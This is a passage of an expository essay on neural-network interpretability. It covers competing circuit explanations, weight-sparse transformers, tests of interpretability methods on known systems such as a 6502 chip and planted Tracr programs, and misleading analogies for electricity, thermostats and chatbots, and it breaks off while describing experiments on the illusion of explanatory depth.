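Research on language models has given mixed results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons from models in three families and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

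*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits were interchangeable, so they may be samples from one redundant mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst could reasonably make and found circuits that were not interchangeable. This is a more serious problem, because the explanation then depends on which of those choices the analyst makes.

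An explanation of one network may not apply to another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All were perfectly accurate. The smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

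### Can several divisions be true?

Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct division and draw an analogy with biology. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one simple activity in a larger mechanism, or explain it by channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is more real. Similarly, a researcher who wants to control a model's output may need coarser features than one who wants to detect deception. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

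This reply works well for the base64 feature, because letters, digits and encoded text all fall under base64, so the coarse and fine descriptions can both be true. It works less well for the exclusive-or network, where the two accounts are equally detailed and give different answers to the same question. Méloux and colleagues held fixed both the behaviour to explain and the way of simplifying it, so we can't reconcile their rival explanations by giving each a different purpose. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the conflict in their experiments either.

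They also ask whether it matters that the explanations are incompatible. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that passes the tests. But 159 incompatible placements are a problem for someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer.

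Hu and colleagues propose reducing the ambiguity by treating the choice of part, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. Under their proposal, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one thing should check whether the other neurons carry the same information without it, and a researcher who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them are enough.

They should then look for whatever stays the same when the network or the method changes. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed. In another study, separately trained autoencoders found different individual features, but together the features covered much the same directions in the activations.

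Both accounts of the exclusive-or network imply that the hidden layer affects the output only through h₁ − 2h₂. An explanation limited to this fact gives less detail about parts, but it doesn't depend on how we divide the layer. Researchers still have to find out whether large models have enough properties that don't depend on the division to explain much of their behaviour.

### Networks built to have parts

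Researchers can train a network that has very few connections instead of searching for parts in an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each correction. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many units.

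They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right type of quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

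The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. A detector is active on every opening bracket, and an attention head averages its activity over the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that in long nested lists the model would write one bracket where two were needed, and even the full model made this mistake. This strongly supports their explanation, because they had not devised it to account for that failure.

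The main drawback is performance. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. For a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model improves both, but the researchers have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted circuits by hand for three tasks chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each circuit took about a day's work.

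Even these models are far from fully readable. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed. For the model trained on stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse version, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary version with the same architecture. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description that passes. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

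*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) proposes building the restriction into the hardware. Today's chips exchange large amounts of information quickly, which makes densely connected networks practical. Chips with slower links would force each part to do more by itself.

They argue by analogy with simpler models, such as decision trees, which are easier to follow than neural networks and often perform as well on small tables of data. The analogy is weakest for language and images, where neural networks perform much better. They also cite a method by Liu and colleagues that penalises connections during training. It made networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

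OpenAI's sparse networks are limited evidence of how ordinary ones work. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may count brackets in the same way, or they may fail for another reason.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The sparse model then serves as a readable stand-in for the ordinary one, much as a transcoder does. The results are preliminary, and researchers would still have to check that the stand-in reaches its answers the same way the original does.

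## What happens when the methods are tried on machines already understood

Researchers can rarely check whether an explanation of a trained network is correct, because nobody knows how the network really works. But they can try the same methods on a machine they already understand and see whether the methods lead to the right explanation.

### A radio that stayed broken

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio, which had about a hundred components. The exercise was a joke with a serious point. He was following a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution.

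His biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Somebody discovers that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long, extendable metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which object a radio needs.

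The objects are presumably two aerials for different wavebands. Every experiment in the story gives a correct result, but none of the biologists can say that an aerial picks up radio waves. Their catalogue would help with a burnt-out component, which looks different from a good one, but not with several wrongly set adjustable components, because their settings don't show in their appearance or connections.

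Lazebnik thought that engineers do better than biologists because they have a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives a capacitor's capacitance and leaves out its colour, and an engineer can recognise an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. Neural networks show that such a language is not enough, because a network's specification gives the exact value of every weight, yet nobody can look at it and recognise the parts that perform particular functions.

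### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real experiment in the same spirit. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor chip used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. Their simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

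Computer science students learn how a chip like this works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder and the registers that hold numbers. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

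One of these methods is to damage a part and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording tried this on a chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and then starting three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as failed if the chip never drew the game's first picture.

| Games that fail when one transistor is stuck | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
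| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor does anything as specific as running a game, although someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. Suppose a transistor helps the adder carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and damaging it prevents the carry. The chip would still add 3 and 4 correctly, but it would add 8 and 8 and get 0. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong fails. The transistor matters to the game because it helps with a carry, which it would also do for any other program.

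Such a transistor might even pass Craver's test for being part of a mechanism, since changing it stops the game and starting the game makes it switch. The mistake was choosing "runs Donkey Kong" as the behaviour to explain.

The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | What it seemed to show | What the chip really does |
|---|---|---|
| Relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors are strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five examples is directly related to the pixel's brightness |
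| Group transistors by their connections | There are several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | It does |
| Summarise all activity as six patterns over time | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real |

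The last result is correct, but Jonas and Kording could only interpret the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. The third method also found some real influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator. But someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told the correct results from the false ones.

An obvious reply is that Jonas and Kording used the methods without any hypothesis about function, and so skipped the step in which Bechtel and Richardson's biologists divide a behaviour into tasks. Someone who suspected that the chip contained an adder could make it do only additions, vary the numbers, and see which transistors affect which digits. Anthropic's researchers studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a similar way.

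Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They describe their experiment as a test of the methods' "naïve use", and say they could have searched for adders if they had known there were any. They also think they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running.

But the reply works better for the chip than for a brain or a network. People know what an adder looks like because they invented it. As Jonas and Kording point out, guessing and testing will lead to the right model of the brain only if the brain is simple enough for somebody to guess how it works. A wrong guess can also mislead. Someone who assumed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds as schoolchildren do would have looked for a carry that the model doesn't seem to use.

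### Planting a program in a transformer

A chip is not much like a neural network, so researchers wanted networks with known workings. Olah had compared a network's weights to a compiled program, and in 2023 a tool called Tracr made the comparison literal by converting short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. *Tracr* (2023) compares earlier interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape.

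One simple program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the text "x a x x", it should give 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. In the compiled transformer, a wide layer marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. A method for finding circuits should find that layer and that head.

Another network can often recover a program from its compiled weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to do this in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. The model reproduced the program exactly in over 30% of tests and produced one that does the same thing in over 70%.

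This success says little about ordinary networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and that none of its features are in superposition. They therefore used training to plant programs in networks that look more natural:

1. Assign each step of the program to a particular attention head or wide layer.
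2. Run the program and the network on two inputs, copy the result of one step from one run into the other, and correct the weights if the network's output then differs from the program's.
3. Copy the activation of a part that has no assigned step, and correct the weights if the output changes.
4. Train the network to give the right answers without any copying.

The third step is new. Without it, parts outside the planted circuit still affected the answers, so the circuit did not fully explain how the network produced them. With it, the 16 main networks passed every test of copied activations on new inputs, and their weights were distributed much like those of ordinary networks.

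The collection now has 86 networks. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of copying them, some parts outside the planted circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though researchers widely distrust this method.

### How often the methods find what was planted

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods of finding circuits on networks whose circuits were already known. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than a method that learns which parts the network can do without. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. So testing methods on known circuits can show that one is better even when tests on disputed circuits can't.

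Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a set of standard tests for such methods, include one network with a planted circuit. Its task is to work out who receives something in a sentence. Each method ranks all the network's connections by importance. The score is the probability that a connection from the planted circuit ranks above one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing should give about 0.5:

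| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Estimate each connection's effect from several small changes to the activations | 0.81 |
| Estimate it from one small change | 0.73–0.78 |
| Learn which connections the network can do without | 0.74 |
| Compare what one part adds with what the next receives, without intervening | 0.71 |
| Rank connections at random | 0.44 |
| Measure the exact effect of replacing each connection | 0.28 |

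The best score, 0.81, is less impressive than it looks. If a network has 1,000 connections and 50 belong to the circuit, a method with that score ranks, on average, about 180 connections from outside the circuit above each connection in it.

Surprisingly, exact measurement did worst, perhaps partly because Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, which can mislead when one part is a backup for another. On GPT-2 Small, the same method scored best on the same task. But nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, so that score measured only how well the selected connections reproduced its behaviour.

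A planted circuit also makes a poor result easier to interpret. Mueller and colleagues tested the hypothesis that Llama 3.1, an open language model, adds by carrying a 1. They used different methods to look for a pattern in its activations that stood for the carry, replaced that pattern with the one from another sum, and compared the model's answer with the one the hypothesis implied. With the method that did best overall, the two matched in at most 65% of cases. This could mean that the method missed part of the carry or that the model doesn't add in that way, whereas a poor result on a planted circuit could only mean that the method missed something.

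The usual measure of a circuit may be flawed. Researchers commonly keep the circuit, replace everything outside it, and check whether the output stays close to the complete network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this measure on ten of the planted programs. They made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some of the planted components for others. They then looked for pairs in which the higher-scoring circuit matched the network's answers less often on new prompts.

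This happened in 0.7–16.3% of pairs of rivals, depending on the program, when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 8–70% when they were zeros. Some rivals scored higher than the planted circuit although they reproduced much less of the network's behaviour.

Geng and colleagues blame the replacements, because the remaining components then receive inputs they would never normally get. In a separate experiment, they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, and the better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them. But their own standard is also based on behaviour, and a circuit can match all of a network's answers without being the planted one.

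Researchers can plant features as well as programs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* planted 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder found 99.9% of them, while another found only three features. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best type found 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to find a rare but dangerous one.

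### Features in a network that has learned nothing

The opposite test is to apply a method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to about 7 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. They had a language model describe a sample of the autoencoders' features, and scored each feature by how well its description predicted where it was active.

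Often, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. When the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the descriptions worked hardly better than chance. The features therefore depended on each token having a consistent vector, but not on anything the layers had learned.

The example features from random networks respond to a particular piece of text, regardless of its meaning. One is active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, "stark raving" or Tony Stark. Another is active on "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

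It isn't mysterious that random weights leave such features intact. If an activation is the sum of two feature directions, h and d, and a layer multiplies it by weights W, the result is:

- W(h + d) = Wh + Wd

The same two features are still present, in new directions. Replacing negative numbers with zero complicates this, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that the features often survive, and that random layers may even make activations look more like sums of a few features. They leave open which effect matters more.

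So a readable description and a good score do not show that a network learned a feature or uses it. But this doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that they are. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Earlier researchers had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks that processed chess games.

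A random network also could not pass a stricter test, such as the swap that changed the year Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted for a journal. It makes no sensible predictions that a swap could change in an orderly way.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the control by keeping the trained network and making parts of the autoencoder random. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for readable features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. For making targeted changes to the network's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The second result is more troubling because it involves intervention. But in the least restricted version, training could still turn each random direction by up to 37 degrees, so the autoencoder could still learn a lot.

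### From a planted program to a network nobody designed

Finding planted programs shows only that a method can find the kind of circuit people plant. Gupta and colleagues warn that their networks are very small and that each does only one task, while a language model does many tasks with the same weights. Their training also puts each step in a chosen part and keeps other parts from contributing, which removes the backups and overlaps that make ordinary networks hard to explain. The team didn't test sparse autoencoders, because such small networks have too few features.

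They therefore treat the collection as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find accurate circuits in these networks won't find them in the largest language models. This is reasonable for most failures, but their results suggest an exception for methods that rely on small changes. The training left the networks unusually insensitive to such changes, which may be why some of these methods did badly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

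The fault that Geng and colleagues found seems to carry over to ordinary language models. They made rival circuits in the same way for four tasks in these models, starting from circuits that people had identified. With replacements from other prompts, the worse of two rivals scored higher in 4.4–7.8% of pairs, which is within the range for the planted programs. Among circuits that four automatic methods had produced for these tasks, the figure was 13.2–24.4%.

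Planting a program in a network also determines in advance whether the network has parts, and which ones. The scores count only the planted circuit as correct, even if another division of the same network would pass the same interventions, as happened with the small exclusive-or networks. A trained language model has no planted circuit to check against, and *Tracr* concedes that nobody is likely ever to compile a complete language model.

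Researchers can use the random-weights control on any network whose weights they can randomise, however large it is and however little they know about it. If their method produces an equally convincing explanation of the random version, they can't credit that explanation to anything the network learned.

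## When a comparison with another machine misleads

Researchers planted programs in networks to test methods on machines they already understood. Psychologists have tested comparisons in a similar way, by checking people's conclusions about electric circuits and home heating against what these machines do.

### Tanks of water and crowds of mice

People often talk about electricity as though it were water. They may be using what they know about water to reason about electricity, or only borrowing words such as "flow" and "pressure". To find out which, Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, compared people who thought of electricity as water with people who thought of it as a crowd pushing through passages. If the comparisons supplied only words, both groups should find the same problems hard.

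The problems began with a circuit that has one battery and one resistor, a component that restricts the current. The current equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so a 6-volt battery and a 3-ohm resistor give 2 amps. People had to say whether the current would rise, fall or stay the same if the circuit had two batteries or two resistors, either in a row or side by side:

| Circuit | Current | Thinking of water | Thinking of a crowd |
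|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in a row | 4 amps | One tank on top of another: twice the height, twice the flow | No obvious counterpart |
| Two batteries side by side | 2 amps | Two tanks at the same level: same height, same flow | No obvious counterpart |
| Two resistors in a row | 1 amp | Two obstacles: less flow | Two gates, one after the other: fewer get through |
| Two resistors side by side | 4 amps | Two obstacles: less flow (wrong) | Two gates next to each other: twice as many get through |

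Structure mapping, the theory that an analogy carries over relations, implies that comparing electricity to water and comparing it to a crowd should help with different problems. Water pressure depends on the height of the water, not its amount, which matches the difference between batteries in a row and batteries side by side. A crowd has nothing that matches a battery as well, but it is easy to see that two gates let more people through than one.

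The water comparison works for resistors in parallel, since two narrow pipes side by side carry twice as much water as one. But people tend to picture each narrow pipe as an obstacle and conclude that two must reduce the flow more than one. One person reasoned this way, then tried the crowd comparison at the experimenter's suggestion and quickly reached the right answer.

In the first experiment, 36 students solved the four problems and then reported how they had thought about electricity. Seven had consistently thought of a fluid and eight of moving objects. As predicted, those who thought of a fluid did better on batteries than on resistors, and those who thought of moving objects did better on resistors. The evidence is limited because the analysis leaves out the other 21 students, who didn't stick to one of these comparisons or misunderstood how water behaves. Gentner and Gentner also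 call the difference statistically significant, but their published test statistic of 4.53 is below the usual threshold of about 4.67 for groups of this size.

In the second experiment, 18 people each learned a comparison with water tanks, with pumps, or with mice that run through gates while a loudspeaker urges them on. The mice comparison helped with resistors, as predicted. When asked about two resistors side by side, the mice group said 93% of the time that the current would be at least as high as with one, compared with 63% for the two water groups. But the tank comparison didn't help with batteries. In one task about the voltage of side-by-side batteries, six of the seven people in the mice group were right, compared with one of the five in the tank group.

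Members of the tank group turned out not to understand tanks, scoring only 35% on questions about how water flows from tanks in the same arrangements. In later interviews, even college-educated people thought that water flows strongly near its source and weakens along the pipe, and people made the same mistake about electric current. So a comparison can carry over people's mistakes about the familiar machine as well as their correct beliefs. That explains why the tank group did badly, but not why the mice group did so well, since the mice group scored no better on questions about mice.

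Gray and Holyoak (2021), writing about analogies in teaching, advise that learners should understand why the familiar thing behaves as it does before they apply that knowledge to the new one.

### A dial that people treat as a tap

Even a comparison with a thermostat can mislead, because people have different ideas of how thermostats work. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed 12 people in Michigan about their heating and found two theories of what the dial does. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace produces, as a tap controls water, so people have to find the setting at which the heat coming in balances the heat leaking out. Someone who holds the valve theory and hears that a cistern is like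 a thermostat may conclude that a slow leak will lower the water level until somebody opens the supply further.

A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the thermostat dial to a car's accelerator. He thought that turning it further made the furnace put out more power, and that mixers and taps worked the same way but light switches did not. When he felt cold, he might turn the dial up high and turn it down again later, although he considered this a little sinful and sometimes just waited.

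The valve theory is common. In a Welsh study, 62% of the residents of 38 houses thought that turning the thermostat up full would heat a cold house to the desired temperature sooner. Among 43 American students, 24% to 46% said they would set it above the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about first. Kempton estimated from such figures that 25–50% of Americans held at least part of the theory.

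The valve theory is also hard to give up. Bill remembered that his parents' heating switched itself on and off at night, which a valve wouldn't do, but he supposed they had a more sophisticated system. During the interview he worked out the feedback theory for himself. Seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Three other people told Kempton they had repeatedly failed to talk a husband or wife out of turning the dial up to heat the house faster.

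Thermostat records from New Jersey show two patterns, one fitting each theory. In one house, people changed the setting when they got up, went out or went to bed. In another, somebody changed it at least once an hour whenever anyone seemed to be awake. Kempton attributes this to a valve theory, but he couldn't interview the household, and he admits that two people may have been fighting over the temperature.

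The wrong theory often serves people well, because several of the things it leads them to expect are true for other reasons:

- They expect to have to turn the dial up in cold weather. The thermostat should make this unnecessary, but in many houses some rooms are draughty or far from the furnace and do get colder.
- They expect to feel warm sooner if they turn it up high. The air warms no faster, but a person who comes into a cold house still feels cold when the air reaches the normal temperature, because the walls and their own clothes haven't warmed up yet.
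- They expect a lower setting to use less fuel, which is true.

One woman's husband, who held the feedback theory, wrongly believed that turning the heating down at night saves nothing, because the furnace has to warm everything up again in the morning. A house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 35°F outside, a house at 55°F loses a third less heat per hour than one at 65°F. The furnace has to replace the heat that the walls and furniture lost overnight, but the fuel it didn't burn while they were cooling offsets this, so the saving from slower heat loss remains.

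Kempton concludes that the valve theory provides about as many useful predictions as the feedback theory, which seems a little generous to the valve theory. Someone who holds the feedback theory can also turn the dial up when they feel cold, and the husband's mistake was about heat loss, not the thermostat. Kempton gives a better reason to prefer the feedback theory, which is that people can correct it by adding to it, whereas they have to replace the valve theory. The valve theory also leads people to adjust the dial more than they need to, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it down.

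How much harm a false comparison does also depends on the machine and how often people adjust it. Some heat pumps switch on an extra electric heater when the room is more than about 2°F below the setting, so turning the dial up does make them produce heat faster, as the valve theory implies. According to *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, which followed 47 flats for a year, about a quarter of households rarely or never adjusted their radiators.

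### Typewriters, filing cabinets and abstract models

A comparison can fail in many more places for a computer, which has hundreds of commands, than for a thermostat, which has one dial. *Analogy considered harmful* (Halasz and Moran, 1982) argued against introducing people to computers by comparing them to something familiar, such as a typewriter or a filing cabinet, and recommended teaching an abstract model of the system itself. Many experts in the early 1980s thought such comparisons were the best way to introduce people to computers.

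An article that byfield (1998) reposted to a mailing list sorts the trouble with such comparisons into three kinds, using "a word processor is like a typewriter" as its example:

- The new machine has something the familiar one lacks. Nobody who thinks of a typewriter will look for a command that replaces one word with another throughout a text.
- The familiar machine has something the new one lacks. A typewriter can fill in a paper form that arrives in the post.
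- Both have it, but it works differently. On a typewriter a blank space is just bare paper, while in a word processor it may be a space, a tab or a line break.

An abstract model avoids these problems because it describes only the new machine. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, people who know a system's components and how they affect each other can try out actions in their heads before choosing one, and so handle tasks that nobody has taught them. Someone who has only memorised sequences of commands can't do this. However, an abstract model takes longer to learn, and a beginner who wants to type a letter may not have the patience.

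### Six comparisons for language models

Lin gives an account of this kind for chatbots. A chatbot's language model works from its fixed weights and the text of the current conversation. The product around the model may store notes or documents separately and copy some into that text. The product also picks each token, using the probabilities the model calculates.

Lin uses this model to diagnose six misconceptions. Each involves a comparison that is partly right, but people draw false conclusions from it:

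| The system is like ... | What is right | What people wrongly conclude | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| autocomplete | Training begins with predicting the next token | It can only continue a text | It can carry out tasks if a product connects it to tools |
| an average of the internet | It learned from an enormous amount of text | Its answers have to be bland | Blandness depends largely on prompts, settings and further training |
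| a lookup table | It can reproduce some passages word for word | Every answer is a copy | Most answers recombine patterns from many texts |
| a diary, or a blank page | Some products store notes, and the weights stay fixed | It learns from every chat, or it keeps nothing | It depends on what the product stores and reuses |
| a neutral machine behind a safety filter | Some products do add filters | Removing the filter would reveal the neutral machine | Further training changes the weights that also hold its knowledge |
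| a human mind, or a parrot | It does many tasks well, without a body or a human life | It has beliefs and goals, or it understands nothing | It uses information sensibly in many tasks without human-like understanding |

Several conclusions drawn from such comparisons have proved wrong. Someone who thought of a language model as autocomplete would not have expected much from connecting it to genetics databases, but one model with that connection scored 0.83 on a test where models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model with public weights. Someone who thought of its censorship as a filter would have expected it to discuss the Tiananmen protests freely outside its official app. The app does have filters, but training also built some of the censorship into the weights, so outside groups had to edit or retrain the weights to reduce it.

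The last row of the table is more open to dispute than the others, because people disagree about what understanding is. But a Canadian tribunal has refused to treat a chatbot as a person. It held Air Canada liable for false information from the airline's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

### What follows from thinking of a database

In the 2025 survey, 45% of Americans thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. That belief will shape what they expect about its errors, its sources and its answers to repeated questions.

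A database returns nothing when it has no record of something, and when it returns a wrong answer, somebody entered it wrongly. A language model always has a probability for every possible next token, so it can produce an answer whether or not its training text contained one. An invented answer is worded as confidently as a correct one, and there is no faulty record to find and fix.

A database can also store the source of each record. A model's weights hold no such list, so when the model gives a reference from memory, it composes the reference the same way as the rest of the answer. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, this led to court papers that cited non-existent cases. Courts responded with orders about disclosing or certifying the use of AI, and Lin points out that some cover AI in general instead of the specific risk of invented sources. Publishers worry more about copying. Two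 warn authors that a model may reproduce large pieces of existing text. This can happen, but Lin thinks uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments are more common.

The same question put to a database twice gets the same answer, unless somebody has changed the record in between. A chatbot's answer can vary because many products pick tokens partly at random. Suppose somebody asks for the year in which an obscure bridge opened, and the model gives 1912 a probability of 60%, 1913 a probability of 30% and 1921 a probability of 10%. If the person asks in two separate conversations, the chance of getting the same year both times is:

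- 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

A setting called temperature can make the most likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the product squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The year 1912 then has a probability of 78%, and the two answers match 65% of the time. If the product always picks the most likely token, it will normally answer 1912 every time, even if the bridge opened in 1913.

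Correcting a database record changes it for every later user, but telling a chatbot that the bridge opened in 1913 changes only the text of that conversation, unless the product saves the correction or the company later trains on it.

Like the valve theory, the database comparison probably survives because it works for most everyday questions. A famous fact is likely to appear many times in a model's training data, so the model is likely to give the right answer consistently. The comparison is also partly true of chatbots that search the web, which can cite real pages. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 33–49%.

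### Unicorns and skin cancer

Lin analyses how these systems work and does not test whether a better comparison would improve people's decisions. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a related question. First, 100 people recruited online wrote 600 analogies to explain the decisions of AI systems. One example of the kind the researchers wanted explains why an AI diagnosed prostate cancer from a pattern of glands by saying that the pattern is a sure sign of the disease, just as a horn on the head is the sign of a unicorn.

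In an experiment, 280 people without medical training then judged possible cases of skin cancer with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. The analogies did not significantly help them accept the AI's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, or understand the system better. They may even have done harm when people could call them up on request. One group saw only the half of the analogy that links the sign to the disease, without the familiar half. This group was less likely than others to reject good advice, but it also accepted more bad advice.

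This is weak evidence about comparisons between machines, because the analogies compare concepts. The unicorn analogy explains how strongly a sign points to a disease, but not how the AI detects the sign or how often the AI is mistaken. People need to know those things to decide whether to trust it. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) uses "analogy" in yet another sense, for explaining one decision by pointing to other cases that differ from each other in the same way.

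### How to make a comparison safer

None of these experiments directly tested a way to prevent false conclusions, but together they suggest some precautions. The simplest is to say where the comparison fails. Gray and Holyoak defend comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen, even though kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, as long as the teacher recognises such shortcomings. The statement has to be specific enough to tell the listener which conclusions to drop. "A chatbot is like a search engine, but it writes the answer itself and may invent the source" is therefore better than "A chatbot is like a search engine, but it isn't perfect."

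A second comparison can expose mistakes that the first one hides, but the two need to have different faults. The person who was wrong about resistors when thinking of pipes was right when thinking of gates. Comparing a language model to a library as well as a database helps very little, because both imply that the answer already exists somewhere. Adding autocomplete to the database comparison is more useful. Someone thinking of a database expects no answer about a book that doesn't exist, but autocomplete suggests the model will give a plausible summary, and this difference shows the person what to check.

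People also need to check the comparison on a case where the two machines would behave differently, and everyday use seldom provides one. Someone could set a thermostat to 68°F on one cold morning and to 85°F on another, and time how long the room takes to reach 68°F. With an ordinary furnace the times should be about the same, which would be evidence against the theory that a thermostat works like a valve.

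To test whether a chatbot simply looks up its answers, a user could make up a book title and ask for a summary. A confident summary would rule out a simple lookup. A reply that it can't find the book would be less informative, because the product may have searched the web, or training may have led the model to report when it lacks information. The user could then turn off web search and ask for the date of a real but obscure event in several new conversations. Different dates would show that the chatbot isn't reading them from a record, but matching dates wouldn't settle the question, because a product that always picks the most likely token would also repeat itself.

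## Whether these explanations give understanding or only the feeling of it

People who think a thermostat works like a tap seldom feel that their explanation lacks anything, because the house gets warm when they turn the dial. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that the sense of understanding a thing is often disconnected from actually understanding it. Psychologists have shown this mostly with household devices, but the same doubt applies to explanations of neural networks, including those that researchers give each other.

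### Rating a zipper twice

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they can explain how a thing works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
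2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

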